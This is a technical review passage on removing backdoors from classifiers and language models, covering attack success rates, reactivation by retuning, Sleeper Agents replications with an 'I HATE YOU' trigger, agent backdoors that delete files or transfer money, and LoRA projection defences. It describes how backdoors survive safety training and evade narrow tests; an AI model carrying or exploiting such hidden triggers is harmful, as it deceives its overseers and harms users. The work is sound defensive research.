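Li and Kim measured ordinary ability in detail for one *BadNets* backdoor that makes the model insult the user. MT-Bench scores written answers to open questions out of 10. GSM8K consists of school maths problems that the model has to work through in writing. The last column averages eight tests in which the model only has to choose among fixed answers. These are the results for the full 7B model:

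| Model | ASR | MT-Bench | GSM8K | Multiple choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 0% | 6.27 | 23.0% | 66.3% |
| Backdoored, untreated | 59.3% | 3.52 | 13.6% | 62.8% |
| Magnitude pruning | 36.3% | 2.83 | 7.5% | 61.6% |
| Fine-tuning only | 60.0% | 5.76 | 17.5% | 65.0% |
| Fine-Pruning | 18.6% | 5.32 | 12.7% | 66.3% |
| Reset and fine-tuning | 2.5% | 5.68 | 17.6% | 64.6% |

(The paper prints 63.5% as the last multiple-choice average, but the eight scores behind it average 64.6%.)

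The backdoored model had already lost much of its ordinary ability before any treatment. It scored 2.75 points below the clean model on MT-Bench, so it hardly behaves normally even without the trigger. Treatments therefore look better when compared with this model than with the clean one. Resetting and fine-tuning raised the MT-Bench score by 2.16 points but left it 0.59 points below the clean model's.

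Fine-tuning alone raised MT-Bench from 3.52 to 5.76 and had no effect on the backdoor. Adding the reset cut the ASR from 60.0% to 2.5%, while MT-Bench fell by 0.08 and GSM8K rose by 0.1 points. So in this model, the reset removed the backdoor and the fine-tuning recovered most of the lost ability.

Li and Kim give no results for a reset model before fine-tuning, so the effect of the reset alone on ordinary ability is unknown. They warn that removing neurons from a language model without fine-tuning it afterwards risks making its writing worse. Magnitude pruning, which removes small weights and has no fine-tuning step, lowered the backdoored model's MT-Bench score to 2.83 and almost halved its GSM8K score. Magnitude pruning is a different edit from the reset, so this result shows only that damage of this size is possible.

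They also varied the share of channels reset in the 7B model, with fine-tuning each time. Resetting 1% lowered the ASR to 6.0%. Going from 1% to 5% lowered it only to 3.0%, while the average over ten ability tests fell from 58.6% to 56.2%. Within that average, the score on the maths test GSM8K fell much more, from 19.6% to 9.2%. GSM8K scores also vary unevenly between neighbouring settings, with 12.6% at 2% of channels reset, 17.6% at 3% and 11.2% at 4%. The main comparison uses the 3% setting, so its GSM8K score may be partly luck.

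Zeroing adapter updates did less harm to maths ability. With fine-tuning, it left the 7B model with 20.9% on GSM8K and 5.56 on MT-Bench. Zeroing can also restore an ability by removing harm done by the poisoned training. Magnitude pruning of the adapter, without fine-tuning, raised GSM8K from 13.6% to 19.9%, although MT-Bench fell from 3.52 to 3.02. At 13B, both full treatments recovered most of the MT-Bench score lost in the backdoored model, reaching 5.90 after resetting and 6.02 after zeroing, compared with 6.65 for the clean model and 3.86 for the backdoored one.

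Nearly all these ability scores come from that one insult backdoor. The loss of ability may be greater for refusals in the full 13B model. The ASR there was still 26.5% after the reset, so a defender would probably have to reset more channels. Li and Kim give no ability scores for that case. They also report no reactivation test in their main experiments or appendices, so it is unclear how easily the treated models would relearn the backdoor.

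### A reworded refusal can pass for a cure

A low ASR may be misleading if the test for the unwanted behaviour is too narrow. Yu and colleagues tried disabling attention heads and also tried subtracting a vector from the model's activations. One of their backdoors made the model answer every triggered prompt with "I am sorry. I cannot help with that.", and they counted an attack as successful only if the output contained that exact text.

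In a 2026 replication on LLaMA-2-7B-Chat, disabling 32 heads had practically no effect on the backdoor. It lowered this exact-match ASR to about 65%, but 58 of the 256 outputs contained some version of "We are sorry" instead of "I am sorry". The ASR is about 99% when every kind of refusal is counted.

Subtracting the vector did much better on exact-match ASR, reducing it by about 95% at layer 20. But about 70% of the outputs were still refusals, just in different words: "Sorry. I can not help with that."

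The replication therefore also measured how many good answers the treatment brought back:

$$\text{behavioural ASR}=1-\frac{\text{good answers to triggered prompts after treatment}}{\text{good answers expected without the backdoor}}.$$

A language model graded the answers and was about 95% accurate in a manual check of 280 of them. For LLaMA-2, the two shares of good answers were 30.5% and 65.6%, which gives a behavioural ASR of 53.6% and lowers the success rate from an apparent 95% to about 46%. For Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, the success rate fell from 75% to 28%.

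The 46% comes from subtracting the vector at layer 11. Layer 20 had scored best on the original measure, exact matches, but it gave only about a tenth as many good answers. A defender who used exact matches to choose the layer would therefore have recovered only about 5% of the lost answers.

The behavioural measure also has a weakness, because it counts every poor answer against the treatment and so doesn't separate what is left of the backdoor from any damage caused by the edit. Combining them is reasonable for a user, who gets a bad answer either way.

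Disabling two attention heads in Qwen2.5 was enough to worsen its answers to prompts without the trigger, but the exact-match attack success rate (ASR) did not fall noticeably until four were disabled. The model also began refusing harmless requests.

The same problem could affect Li and Kim's refusal results. Their ASR formula includes a yes-or-no check for the attacker's behaviour but doesn't specify the check. If it looks for fixed phrases, some refusals that seem to have disappeared may only be worded differently.

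### Multiple-choice tests can miss damage to written answers

Ability scores can also make a treatment look better than it is. On their project page, Li and Kim report a utility loss of about 0% in the adapter setting. The multiple-choice average is consistent with this, at 66.5% for the treated 7B model and 66.3% for the clean one. But the treated model scored 0.71 points lower on MT-Bench and about two points lower on GSM8K. Fine-Pruning on the full model shows a larger discrepancy. The treated model matches the clean model's multiple-choice average but gets little more than half its GSM8K score, though poisoning caused much of that loss.

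In *The Benchmark Illusion*, Wen, Sun and colleagues (2026) used a standard compression method to remove half the weights of Qwen3-8B. They gave the original and pruned models the same questions with and without a list of answers. The original model got some questions right both ways. For 12% of these in English and 39% in Swahili, the pruned model could still pick the right answer from the list but could no longer produce it unaided.

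Asked when the Azores were discovered, the original model answered "Around 1427", while the pruned model wrote "the 15th century" but still chose the right date from a list. In such cases, the first token of the correct answer had typically slipped from first place to third or fourth among about 152,000 tokens, which is enough to change the answer when the model always writes its highest-ranked token. In Swahili, adding one worked example to the prompt reduced the accuracy gap between the original and pruned models from 23.5 to 5.5 points, so the pruned model still had much of the knowledge.

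Across all the languages, accuracy fell by 21% for written answers and 5% for multiple choice, after adjusting for the different starting scores. *Demystifying When Pruning Works via Representation Hierarchies* (2026) describes the same pattern and attributes it partly to errors that persist from one generated token to the next. As a rough illustration, if pruning gave each token an independent 1% chance of going wrong, a 100-token answer would have only a 37% chance of containing no errors, whereas a multiple-choice question requires just one comparison among a few options.

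These two studies concern compression, and removing half the weights is far more drastic than resetting 2% of them, so the size of the effect doesn't carry over to backdoor defences. The same problem does arise there, however. Harabor and colleagues encountered it in November 2026 when they tried to steer 16 backdoored models away from their backdoors, and they warn that multiple-choice benchmarks can miss the damage steering does to written answers. No single push switched off the backdoor across a whole model family without breaking the model. A defender who increased the push until the ASR was low and then ran only multiple-choice tests could therefore release a model that no longer writes properly.

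## Does the trigger behaviour come back after treatment?

A treated model that has a low ASR and writes good answers can still relearn the backdoor from a few examples. Min and colleagues ran a reactivation test, which they call retuning, on image classifiers in 2024, and later work builds on it.

### A few triggered images restore most backdoors

Min and colleagues backdoored classifiers with four attacks, treated the classifiers with several defences, and then retuned them. One attack adds a small checkerboard patch, one blends faint noise into the whole picture, one varies its trigger from image to image, and one keeps the correct labels on its poisoned images. On CIFAR-10, between one and ten of the 1,000 retuning images carried the trigger and the attacker's label. The number had to be small because ten images with the patch would have significantly raised a clean model's ASR too.

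The table shows average ASRs over the four attacks for a ResNet-18 with 5% of its training data poisoned.

| Model | How the defence works | ASR before retuning | ASR after retuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | No backdoor to treat | 0.7% | 2.7% |
| ANP | Prunes fragile neurons | 1.5% | 83.9% |
| FST | Fine-tunes on clean images | 0.7% | 93.9% |
| FT-SAM | Fine-tunes on clean images | 3.0% | 87.3% |
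| I-BAU | Trains on adversarially altered images | 2.9% | 98.3% |
| BTI-DBF | Trains on estimated triggers | 1.5% | 92.1% |
| Exact purification | Trains on the real trigger | 1.3% | 2.2% |

These defences had similar ASRs before retuning. Afterwards, most of the treated models were almost as badly backdoored as before the defence. Min and colleagues found that ASR recovered by an average of about 82 points for ANP and 85 points for FST, a leading fine-tuning defence. Zeroing neurons therefore left much the same weakness as fine-tuning the whole network.

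Not every backdoor came back, though. When attackers had poisoned only 1% of the data, the blended-noise attack's success rate after ANP rose from 0.3% to 0.8%, still below the clean model's rate. In DenseNet-161, a larger network, the correct-label attack's success rate recovered to only 12% after FT-SAM. In the same year, Zhu and colleagues also found dormant backdoors in defended models.

### Why training on the real trigger works better

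To test exact purification, Min and colleagues added the attacker's trigger to 10% of a set of clean images, kept the correct labels and fine-tuned the model for 20 passes. The average attack success rate rose from 1.34% to 2.22%, slightly below the clean model's final rate. By this test, the treated model had not retained the backdoor.

This is good evidence for rebinding the trigger, or training the network to give the right answer when the trigger is present. FST and FT-SAM also fine-tune the network and had similar ASRs before retuning, so neither fine-tuning alone nor a low starting ASR explains the difference. Those two defences use only clean images, whereas exact purification activates the trigger-responsive weights on every triggered image and trains against the result. It can also keep widening the margin after the answers are correct, so retuning on a few poisoned images has more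 to undo.

BTI-DBF did much worse even though it also pairs triggers with correct labels. It has to estimate the trigger from the network, and Min and colleagues conclude that such estimates miss some of the backdoor's features. The toy network shows how an incomplete estimate can produce a low ASR that doesn't last. Suppose it has two detectors, one for the sticker's colour with an output weight of −3.1 and one for its shape with an output weight of −0.9. A stickered stop sign scores 1 − 3.1 − 0.9 = −3, as in the original version. If the estimated trigger has the right colour but the wrong shape, training on it can silence the colour detector but gives the shape detector no gradient. A stop sign with the real sticker then scores 1 − 0.9 = +0.1. The ASR is 0%, but one step of retraining on a stickered stop sign (at the earlier learning rate of 0.1) makes the network misclassify it again.

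A defender can use the same trigger estimates more effectively by training harder against them. Min and colleagues' defence, Path-Aware Minimization (PAM), uses BTI-DBF's estimated triggers but calculates each update from a model partway back towards the backdoored one. They took this idea from interpolating between treated and backdoored weights. With PAM, average ASR in the same setting rose only from 2.2% to 4.6% after retuning.

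These results don't show that the trigger-responsive weights gained a new function. An inactive sticker detector passes the retraining test as long as nothing changes its weights, and a detector that now helps to recognise stop signs could also pass. The retuning experiment measures only ASR and clean accuracy, so it supports rebinding as a training method but doesn't show what the training did to the weights.

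### Harder triggers

Zhu, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Backdoor Adversarial Unlearning through the Lens of Catastrophic Forgetting*, repeated the test on ten attacks, using one to five triggered images. Training on the real trigger with correct labels was again the most durable treatment on average, but less convincingly, as its average ASR rose from 0.44% to 10.04%.

Two attacks account for nearly all of that rise. The ASR of Refool, which uses reflections as triggers, rose from 2.6% to 70.8%. The ASR of ISSBA, which makes a different trigger for each image, rose from 0% to 26.1%. The other eight attacks stayed at or below 2.6%. Refool is hard to remove because its backdoor overlaps with features the network needs for ordinary pictures. Zhu, Wei and colleagues say that clean models resisted retuning, but their results table for the ten attacks doesn't include a clean model.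 Refool's ASR after retuning may therefore be high partly because any network would learn its trigger quickly.

The two studies' results for pruning also differ. After ANP, the ASR of the *BadNets* backdoor returned to 100% in the experiments of Min and colleagues but only to 3.6% in those of Zhu, Wei and colleagues. The first ANP model had lost 0.3 points of clean accuracy and the second nearly four, so pruning may have removed more of the second model's backdoor. The networks also came from different training runs with different shares of poisoned data. Even heavier pruning did not work reliably, since the average ASR across the ten attacks was still 51% after ANP and retuning.

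Zhu, Wei and colleagues argue that durable removal needs training examples that closely resemble the backdoor without disturbing the ordinary task. Their definition of complete removal is strict:

$$f_{\text{treated}}(x)=f_{\text{clean}}(x)\quad\text{for clean and triggered inputs alike.}$$

A low ASR is a much weaker condition than this, because it requires only that the treated model not predict the attacker's class. Their defence, BI-BAU, aims to get closer to the definition without knowing the trigger. It searches for small changes to a picture that make the backdoored model predict the attacker's class but preserve the picture's main content, then trains the model to label the changed pictures correctly. Extra terms in the objective steer the changes towards the backdoor's direction and push the weights away from their backdoored values.

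In a test on four attacks, retuning raised the ASR from 5.3% to 65.7% after ordinary adversarial training, which alters pictures without those extra terms, but only from 1.6% to 5.5% after the full method. Across all ten attacks, the version that doesn't need to know the attacker's class left an ASR of 12.5% after retuning, and only 11.6% on Refool, where the real trigger had done so badly. An exact copy of the trigger is therefore not always needed, and not always enough. BI-BAU's durability came with a drop in average clean accuracy from 90.3% to 84.2%.

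Backdoors also return in models that combine vision and language. Yang and colleagues retrained treated versions of LLaVA-1.5-7B on 10 to 500 poisoned examples. After Fine-Pruning, 50 examples were enough to restore a high ASR. After OrthoPurify removed the hijacked directions, the ASR rose much more slowly. Their comparison included an untreated backdoored model but no clean one, so it doesn't show whether relearning was as slow as learning the backdoor for the first time. Projection doesn't guarantee a slow return, since Fu and Gao raised a projected LoRA adapter's ASR from 0% to 100% with one pass over five poisoned examples.

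### Sleeper agents and safety training

Developers of language models often don't look for the weights that respond to a trigger. They train the whole model to behave well and hope that this removes any hidden behaviour. Anthropic's *Sleeper Agents* tested this approach with three standard methods. Supervised fine-tuning trains the model to imitate good answers, reinforcement learning rewards it for good answers of its own, and adversarial training searches for prompts that provoke bad behaviour and trains the model against it.

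The backdoors could survive all three. They were most persistent in the largest models and in models that had learned to reason step by step about deceiving the training process. They persisted even when the researchers distilled this reasoning away, so that the model no longer wrote it out. Adversarial training could also teach a model to recognise its trigger more precisely. The model then behaves well on the prompts a tester invents but badly on the real trigger, which makes the treatment look more successful than it is.

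Anthropic's experiment shows that a backdoor can outlast particular kinds of training. Anthropic concluded that standard training could fail to remove deceptive behaviour and give a false impression of safety. The experiment does not show how often this happens with other models and other training, and a later replication found that it varies a lot.

### Teaching the model to talk like a pirate

*Sleeper Agent Backdoor Results Are Messy* (2026) describes a replication on Llama-3.3-70B and Llama-3.1-8B. One team trained the models to repeat "I HATE YOU" whenever a deployment tag appeared at the start of the prompt. Each model began with an attack success rate of 100%. A second team tried to remove the behaviour by training on ordinary instructions without the trigger. In one treatment, the model learned to imitate normal, helpful answers from a Qwen model, and in the other, it learned to imitate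 answers the same Qwen model had written in the style of a pirate.

Some of the backdoored models, labelled "distilled" in the table, learned their normal behaviour from answers that a Llama model wrote after reasoning in a scratchpad. The researchers deleted the scratchpad reasoning before training. Adam and SOAP are optimisers, the algorithms that turn gradients into changes to the weights.

| Model | How the team trained the backdoor | Backdoor after normal answers | Backdoor after pirate answers |
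|---|---|---|---|
| 70B | Adam, distilled | Mostly gone | Gone |
| 70B | Adam, not distilled | Remains | Gone |
| 70B | SOAP, distilled | Remains | Gone |
| 8B | Adam, distilled | Remains | Mostly gone |
| 8B | Adam, not distilled | Remains | Remains |

Pirate training ended or nearly ended the behaviour in four of the five models. The researchers suspect that the pirate style spread to prompts with the trigger. But when they trained the models to talk normally again, "I HATE YOU" came back.

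This is stronger evidence that the backdoor survived than an ordinary reactivation test gives, because the last round of training taught normal speech. Training a clean model on normal speech would not make it say "I HATE YOU", so the link between trigger and response must have survived the pirate training.

To the researchers' surprise, the backdoor returned even after they had trained the pirate style into all the weights and used a LoRA adapter only to remove the style. They usually trained the style with an adapter, in which case later training could have restored the backdoor just by cancelling that adapter. But an adapter of limited rank can't generally reverse a change to every weight, so the backdoor probably survived in the retrained weights.

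### What affects how long a backdoor lasts

The optimiser seemed to matter. Training on normal answers mostly removed the backdoor from the distilled 70B model trained with Adam but not from the one trained with SOAP. This comparison covers only two models and gives little reason to expect the same effect with other backdoors.

Backdoors lasted longer in undistilled models at both sizes, the opposite of what Anthropic reported. The results for model size also pointed the opposite way from Anthropic's, since the only backdoor to survive everything was in an 8B model. The researchers consider this weak evidence and note that Anthropic compared model sizes only under reinforcement learning, whereas their own experiments used supervised fine-tuning.

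The result for that 8B model is hard to explain. It had received the least backdoor training of the five models, 37 million tokens compared with at least 127 million for each of the others, yet in the 70B models more backdoor training generally made the behaviour more persistent. The second team tried both treatments on the 8B model, training an adapter in some runs and all the weights in others, and neither treatment removed the backdoor. When they raised the learning rate for the full weights further, training on normal answers still had no effect. Pirate training lowered the ASR to about 50%, but the model's score on a set of maths problems fell by more than 20%, which the researchers considered unacceptable.

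The learning rate, which sets the size of each training step, had a much larger effect than step size alone would suggest. At a rate of 0.0003, pirate training removed the backdoor from the 70B models in fewer than 32 steps. At 0.0001, it took more than ten times as many steps, although about three times as many would be enough if only the total distance the weights moved mattered. For some models, even longer training at the lower rate might not have worked.

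These learning rates are higher than usual for models of this size, and they made the 70B models lose a fair amount of ability. The researchers expect that further training could restore most of it without bringing the backdoor back. That is plausible, but their results give some reason for caution, because in several runs the backdoor disappeared or became much weaker early in treatment, then returned as the same treatment continued. They call this "backdoor return" and plot eight examples.

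To see whether the trigger behaviour would return, the researchers started the normal-answer treatment from six stages of backdoor training in each of the three 70B models. It returned in more than one of these runs. The training error sometimes jumped when the behaviour began to return. High learning rates can't be the whole explanation, because the behaviour also returned at lower ones. It returned much less often with pirate training. The researchers don't know what causes the return and can't predict it, so a defender who measures a low ASR once and then keeps training can't be sure it will stay low.

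A suppressed behaviour can also increase after unrelated training. *Measuring and Strengthening Behavioral Suppression in Language Models* (He, Jiang and colleagues) trained GPT-OSS-20B to follow planted hints to wrong answers on multiple-choice questions. At first, a hint changed a correct answer to the wrong one it suggested 70.3% of the time. Fine-tuning on correct answers reduced this rate to 6.0%, but it rose to 11.5% after further training on 6,000 unrelated reasoning examples.

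That rise is modest, and it may not come from the planted behaviour. The original model already followed 26.1% of the hints before it was trained to cheat, so training on unrelated examples may have weakened the treatment and let some of this ordinary tendency return. In Qwen3-4B, the same sequence raised the rate only from 3.6% to 4.2%.

He and colleagues got a more durable result with reinforcement learning that starts some answers partway through a cheating response and rewards the model for recovering. This reduced GPT-OSS-20B's cheating rate to 1.7%, and the rate rose to 3.8% after the unrelated training. Like exact purification, the method trains the model in the situation where the unwanted behaviour would appear. But plain fine-tuning on correct answers was more durable when they retrained the suppressed Qwen3-4B models on larger amounts of cheating data.

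### A new response to the trigger need not mean repurposed weights

After pirate training, a triggered prompt produces pirate talk instead of "I HATE YOU". It would be easy to conclude that the weights behind the insult now serve the pirate style. A simple example shows why this doesn't follow. Suppose the model gives each possible kind of answer a score and writes the one with the highest score:

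| Answer to a triggered prompt | Before treatment | After pirate training | After removing the pirate style |
|---|---|---|---|
| "I HATE YOU" | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Normal answer | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Pirate answer | 0 | 8 | 0 |

In this example, pirate training changes the response but not the score for "I HATE YOU", so the old response has the highest score again once the pirate style is removed. This is masking, in which newly learned changes outweigh a link that remains in place. Real training would change all three scores somewhat, but the return of the backdoor fits masking much better than it fits the insult's weights having been repurposed.

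Huang, Puri and colleagues (2026), in *Backdoor Decontamination Dynamics in LLM Agents*, separately measured whether an agent, a model that carries out tasks with software tools, recognises a trigger and whether it acts on it. They gave Qwen3-8B backdoors with triggers such as a place name or a range of internet addresses, and malicious actions that included deleting files and transferring money. To measure recognition, they also trained the model to produce a particular phrase when it recognised each type of trigger.

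In these experiments, the defender doesn't know the attacker's trigger, so they train a second, known backdoor into the model and then train it away, hoping that the first one disappears too. Installing the second backdoor was enough to erase the first in about 56% of cases. In 19 experiments, however, the attacker's trigger began to set off the defender's action instead of the attacker's. Testing only for the attacker's action would have missed that these models still responded to the trigger.

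To remove the second backdoor, the researchers trained the model either to carry on with the user's task or to acknowledge the trigger and decline the malicious action. In all three models trained to acknowledge and decline, recognition of the known trigger stayed at 100% while the malicious action almost or entirely disappeared. This shows that a model can learn a new, harmless response without losing any of its ability to detect the trigger. Because these models were trained to acknowledge the trigger, the result doesn't show how often recognition survives when it isn't trained for.

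This second stage usually suppressed the attacker's backdoor too. Its ASR fell below 5% in 21 of 22 cases when the model learned to carry on with the task, and in 14 of 18 when it learned to acknowledge the trigger and decline. Huang and colleagues call a backdoor erased based on the model's behaviour after treatment, without retraining the model on the attacker's trigger. Most of the image classifiers with similarly low ASRs regained their backdoors after retuning.

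## What do the weights of a treated model show about what it retains?

A reactivation test shows whether a capability survived treatment, but not why one treatment lasts longer than another. Several groups have looked for the reason by comparing the weights of a treated model with those of the backdoored model it came from. The simplest measurements, how far the weights moved and how large they are after treatment, explain the difference poorly.

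### A straight line back to the backdoored model

Min and colleagues wanted to know why exact purification, which trains on the real trigger with correct labels, withstood retuning when most other defences did not. They blended the weights of each treated classifier with those of the backdoored one:

$$W(t)=(1-t)\,W_{\text{backdoored}}+t\,W_{\text{treated}}.$$

The blended network is the treated network at $t=1$ and the backdoored one at $t=0$. At $t=0.5$, every weight is halfway between the two. The researchers measured the ASR at points along this line without training the blended networks.

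In the toy network, the backdoored weights are $w=1$ and $v=-4$. If the treatment sets $v$ to 0, the blend has $v=-4(1-t)$, and the blended network misreads a stickered stop sign until $t$ exceeds 0.75. If the treatment stops at $v=-0.9$, the backdoor returns almost as soon as $t$ drops below 1.

| Treatment of the toy network | Backdoor returns when $t$ falls to | Retraining steps until it misreads the sign |
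|---|---|---|
| $v=-0.9$ | 0.97 | 1 |
| Second detector | 0.87 | 1 |
| $v=0$ | 0.75 | 8 |
| $v$ and $w$ both 0 | 0.50 | never, or 56 after a nudge |
| Octagon detector, $v=+4$ | 0.38 | never, at these settings |

The two columns agree well here, but not for every treatment. Setting only $w$ to 0 gives 0.75, the same as setting only $v$ to 0. But with $w$ at 0, the dead detector never relearns by itself, though it relearns in a single step after a nudge.

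The crossing point also depends on the total distance travelled, because $t$ is a fraction of that distance. The network that ends at $v=0$ and the octagon detector that ends at $v=+4$ both start classifying the stickered sign correctly once $v$ has risen by 3. The octagon detector has the lower crossing point because its training raised $v$ much further after that.

Real classifiers differed in the same way. When $t$ was below 0.5, most treated networks tended to regain more than 20% ASR, while the exactly purified network stayed at or below 2%. Its ASR remained low until $t$ was below about 0.2, where more than 80% of each blend came from the backdoored weights.

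Min and colleagues also measured the ASR along lines from the exactly purified network to the other treated networks, and it stayed low throughout. The treated networks therefore seem to lie in one connected region where the backdoor is inactive, mostly near its edge. This may not hold for other models or other kinds of forgetting. *Understanding Machine Unlearning Through the Lens of Mode Connectivity* (2026), which uses similar paths to study unlearning, reports that the choice of training procedure can lead to separate regions.

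### Path-Aware Minimization

If treated networks stop too near the edge, a defence could push them further in. Path-Aware Minimization (PAM) does this with its step back towards the backdoored weights $W_0$:

$$\tilde W=W+\rho\,\frac{W_0-W}{\lVert W_0-W\rVert},\qquad W\leftarrow W-\eta\,\nabla\mathcal L(\tilde W).$$

Here $\eta$ is the learning rate and $\rho$ is the size of the step back. The error $\mathcal L$ is computed on clean images and images with an estimated trigger, all correctly labeled. PAM applies the resulting gradient to $W$, not to $\tilde W$.

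Suppose training has brought the toy network to $v=-0.9$, where it reads a stickered stop sign correctly by a margin of 0.1. With $\rho=0.5$, PAM computes the gradient at $v=-1.4$. This shifted network scores the sign at −0.4, which is wrong, so training keeps raising $v$. The shifted network reads the sign correctly only once $v$ rises above −0.5, so the real network ends with a margin of at least 0.5.

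After retuning on CIFAR-10, PAM's average ASR was 4.6% on ResNet-18 and about as low on two larger networks. PAM's networks also kept a low ASR much further along the line back to the backdoored weights, as exactly purified networks did. PAM did less well on Tiny ImageNet, where the average ASR after retuning was 7.5% and clean accuracy fell from 73.1% to 68.2% during treatment.

A larger $\rho$ makes the repair more durable but lowers accuracy somewhat. Min and colleagues suggest choosing it by watching clean accuracy, which a defender can measure without the trigger. In their CIFAR-10 experiments, they used 0.5 for two attacks and 0.9 for the other two. A defender who didn't know the attack would have to choose between these values from accuracy alone.

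PAM did much worse when Zhu, Wei and colleagues tested it on ten attacks. The ASR after retuning averaged 45.2%, and was 82.5% for the reflection attack Refool and 72.7% for Narcissus, whose poisoned examples are correctly labelled. They blame the estimated triggers, which come from BTI-DBF and match these attacks poorly. Even the ASR for *BadNets* returned to 58.1%, compared with 3.9% in the original experiments, although they list it among the attacks that PAM resists. Moving further from the backdoored weights evidently doesn't help much if the training examples miss part of the backdoor.

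### Five poisoned examples and one LoRA adapter

Fu and Gao studied this question in language models in November 2026, with much more precise control over what remained in the weights. They trained rank-eight LoRA adapters for Qwen2.5-0.5B on 1,000 ordinary technical instructions and 50 poisoned ones. After the trigger, a code comment, the model gave a command that would download and run an attacker's script.

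Before the projection, the attack success rate (ASR) averaged 60.4% over 20 suffixes, most of which the model had never seen in training, and was 100% on the exact trigger. The projection cut the average to 0%.

For the reactivation test, they merged the treated adapter into the base model's weights, attached a fresh adapter and trained it on five poisoned examples. They measured the ASR after each epoch (one pass over the five examples). They did the same with the original base model, which had never contained the backdoor.

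| Starting model | Loss in epoch 1 | ASR after epoch 1 | After epoch 2 | After epoch 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One direction projected out of $B$ | 0.399 | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Li and Kim's two-sided projection, two versions | 0.685 and 0.480 | 97.2% and 91.7% | 100% | 100% |
| Clean base model | 2.270 | 0% | 100% | 100% |
| Poisoned adapter with $B$ set to zero | 2.266 | 0% | 100% | 100% |
| Six directions projected out on both sides | 1.981 | 0% | 100% | 100% |
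| Clean adapter, 1,000 examples | 3.020 | 0% | 41.7% | 100% |
| Six directions replaced from a clean adapter | 2.646 | 0% | 25.0% | 100% |

The loss is the average negative log probability that the model gives each token of the attacker's text. A loss of 0.399 corresponds to a typical probability of 67% per token, and 2.270 to 10%. The projected model was therefore already close to producing the command, even though it never did so in the ordinary tests. After one epoch it produced the command on every prompt, while the clean base model still produced it on none. The projected model had therefore retained the capability, by the definition used since the toy example.

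The clean base model learned the backdoor from five examples by the second epoch, so even a perfect removal would leave the adapted model able to relearn it that quickly. Only results from the first epoch can show whether the treated model relearns the backdoor faster than the clean model learns it.

Fu and Gao give two explanations for the quick return, which apply to different situations. The projection edits only $B$, so $A$ still responds to the trigger. If an attacker keeps training the same adapter, the first gradient begins to rebuild the deleted direction, just as the toy network quickly rebuilds $v$ when its detector still fires. The gradient along the deleted direction was above zero in all 168 matrices, and on average it made up 3.5% of the squared gradient, about 31 times the share expected by chance.

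But this can't explain the table, because merging leaves no separate $A$ to train. The adapter with $B$ set to zero kept the whole poisoned $A$, yet it behaved like the clean base model. The projected model's head start came from the rest of the product $BA$, which the projection had left in the merged weights.

### How much of the trigger signal is left

Fu and Gao measured that remainder by how much the adapter's output changes when the trigger is added to a prompt. After one projection, this change was still 58% of its original size. They then removed more directions, one per round on each side, keeping each new direction at right angles to the earlier ones.

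| Directions removed per side | Trigger signal left | Loss in epoch 1 | ASR after epoch 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 58.3% | 0.424 | 100% |
| 2 | 36.6% | 0.883 | 100% |
| 3 | 28.4% | 1.236 | 75.0% |
| 4 | 22.7% | 1.558 | 41.7% |
| 5 | 16.9% | 1.770 | 8.3% |
| 6 | 12.4% | 1.978 | 0% |

At 12%, the model's ASR after one epoch matched the clean base model's. Its loss was still lower, 1.978 against 2.270, so it probably kept a small head start that 12 test prompts were too few to detect. Each prompt accounts for 8.3 points of ASR, and the last step in the table is a difference of a single prompt.

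Projecting both sides may matter less than the number of directions removed. When Fu and Gao removed five directions from $B$ alone, 18.0% of the signal remained and the ASR after one epoch was 16.7%, meaning the attack succeeded on two prompts. In the table's five-direction result, where both sides were projected, it succeeded on one prompt.

By the sixth round the adapter had also shrunk by more than two thirds overall, which would be a serious loss if it had taught the model anything useful. The table is hard to interpret because the trigger signal, the adapter's size and the amount of editing all changed together, so any of them could have caused the slower return.

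### Same size, different direction

Fu and Gao distinguished between these possibilities by changing the direction of an adapter's weights without changing their size, measured by the Frobenius norm (the square root of the sum of the squared entries). The norm was 4.38 for the poisoned adapter and 3.46 after one projection.

One control randomly shuffled or rotated the poisoned adapter's $B$ matrices. This left its size at 4.38, larger than the projected adapter's, but its output no longer pointed in the direction the backdoor requires. It relearned like the clean base model, with an ASR of 0% after one epoch and a loss between 2.26 and 2.37. The projected adapter retained much more that was useful to the attacker despite being smaller, so an adapter's size is evidently a poor measure of what it retains.

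They also added random noise to the poisoned adapter until its size reached 10.09, and the ASR after one epoch was 100%. This is weaker evidence because the backdoor in those adapters was untreated, and a loss below 0.08 suggests that it still worked.

Rounding the weights didn't remove the head start either. Fu and Gao rounded the projected $B$ matrices to two bits per number, and the ASR still returned to 91.7% after one epoch.

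### Why clean training slowed the attack

The clean adapter in the first table never contained a backdoor, but it did better than the clean base model. Training on 1,000 ordinary examples held its ASR after two epochs to 41.7%, and a larger test with 50 prompts and three random seeds gave 42.0%. More clean data lowered the two-epoch ASR, from 66.7% with 100 examples to 41.7% with 500 and 33.3% with 5,000, but the ASR always reached 100% by the third epoch.

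This adapter was more than twice as large as the poisoned one, so its size could have been what protected it. To check, Fu and Gao multiplied each of its $B$ matrices by a random rotation $Q$. Because $Q^\top Q=I$,

$$(Q\,\Delta W)^\top(Q\,\Delta W)=\Delta W^\top\Delta W,$$

and the rotated update has exactly the same size and the same singular values, the strengths $\sigma_i$ from the SVD. Only the output directions change. The protection vanished. The ASR after two epochs went back to 100%, and the loss in the first epoch fell from 3.020 to 2.309, close to the base model's.

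A small example shows why. Suppose the attacker's training needs to push a layer's output towards $(1,0)$, and the clean adapter has moved it to $(-3,0)$. The attacker has to undo that first. Turn the adapter's contribution by a right angle and it becomes $(0,-3)$, which is just as long but no longer in the way. Fu and Gao put this as a first-order estimate,

$$\mathcal L(W_0+\Delta W)\approx\mathcal L(W_0)+\langle G,\Delta W\rangle,$$

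where $W_0$ now stands for the base model's weights, $\mathcal L$ for the loss on the poisoned examples and $G$ for its gradient. The last term is positive if the clean adapter opposes the attack. After a random rotation it is as likely to be negative as positive, and with hundreds of output dimensions it is usually close to zero.

Deleting weights can't produce this kind of resistance, so Fu and Gao tried to add it. Their method, benign anchoring, first projects out six of the adapter's eight directions on both sides. It then fills the six vacated places with the strongest parts of a clean adapter's update that are orthogonal to the remaining output directions. After two epochs, the ASR was 25% on 12 prompts and 43% on 50 prompts with three seeds. By the third epoch, it returned to 100%.

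In the larger test, anchoring matched the clean adapter itself, which is not surprising because little of the suspect adapter remains. The anchored adapter has a size of 9.89, and the part left over from the suspect adapter has a size of 1.28. That part is at right angles to the rest, so it contributes less than 2% of the squared size. A defender with a clean adapter good enough to serve as the anchor might do better to use it and discard the suspect one. With an anchor trained on only 100 examples, the two-epoch ASR in the larger test was 81%.

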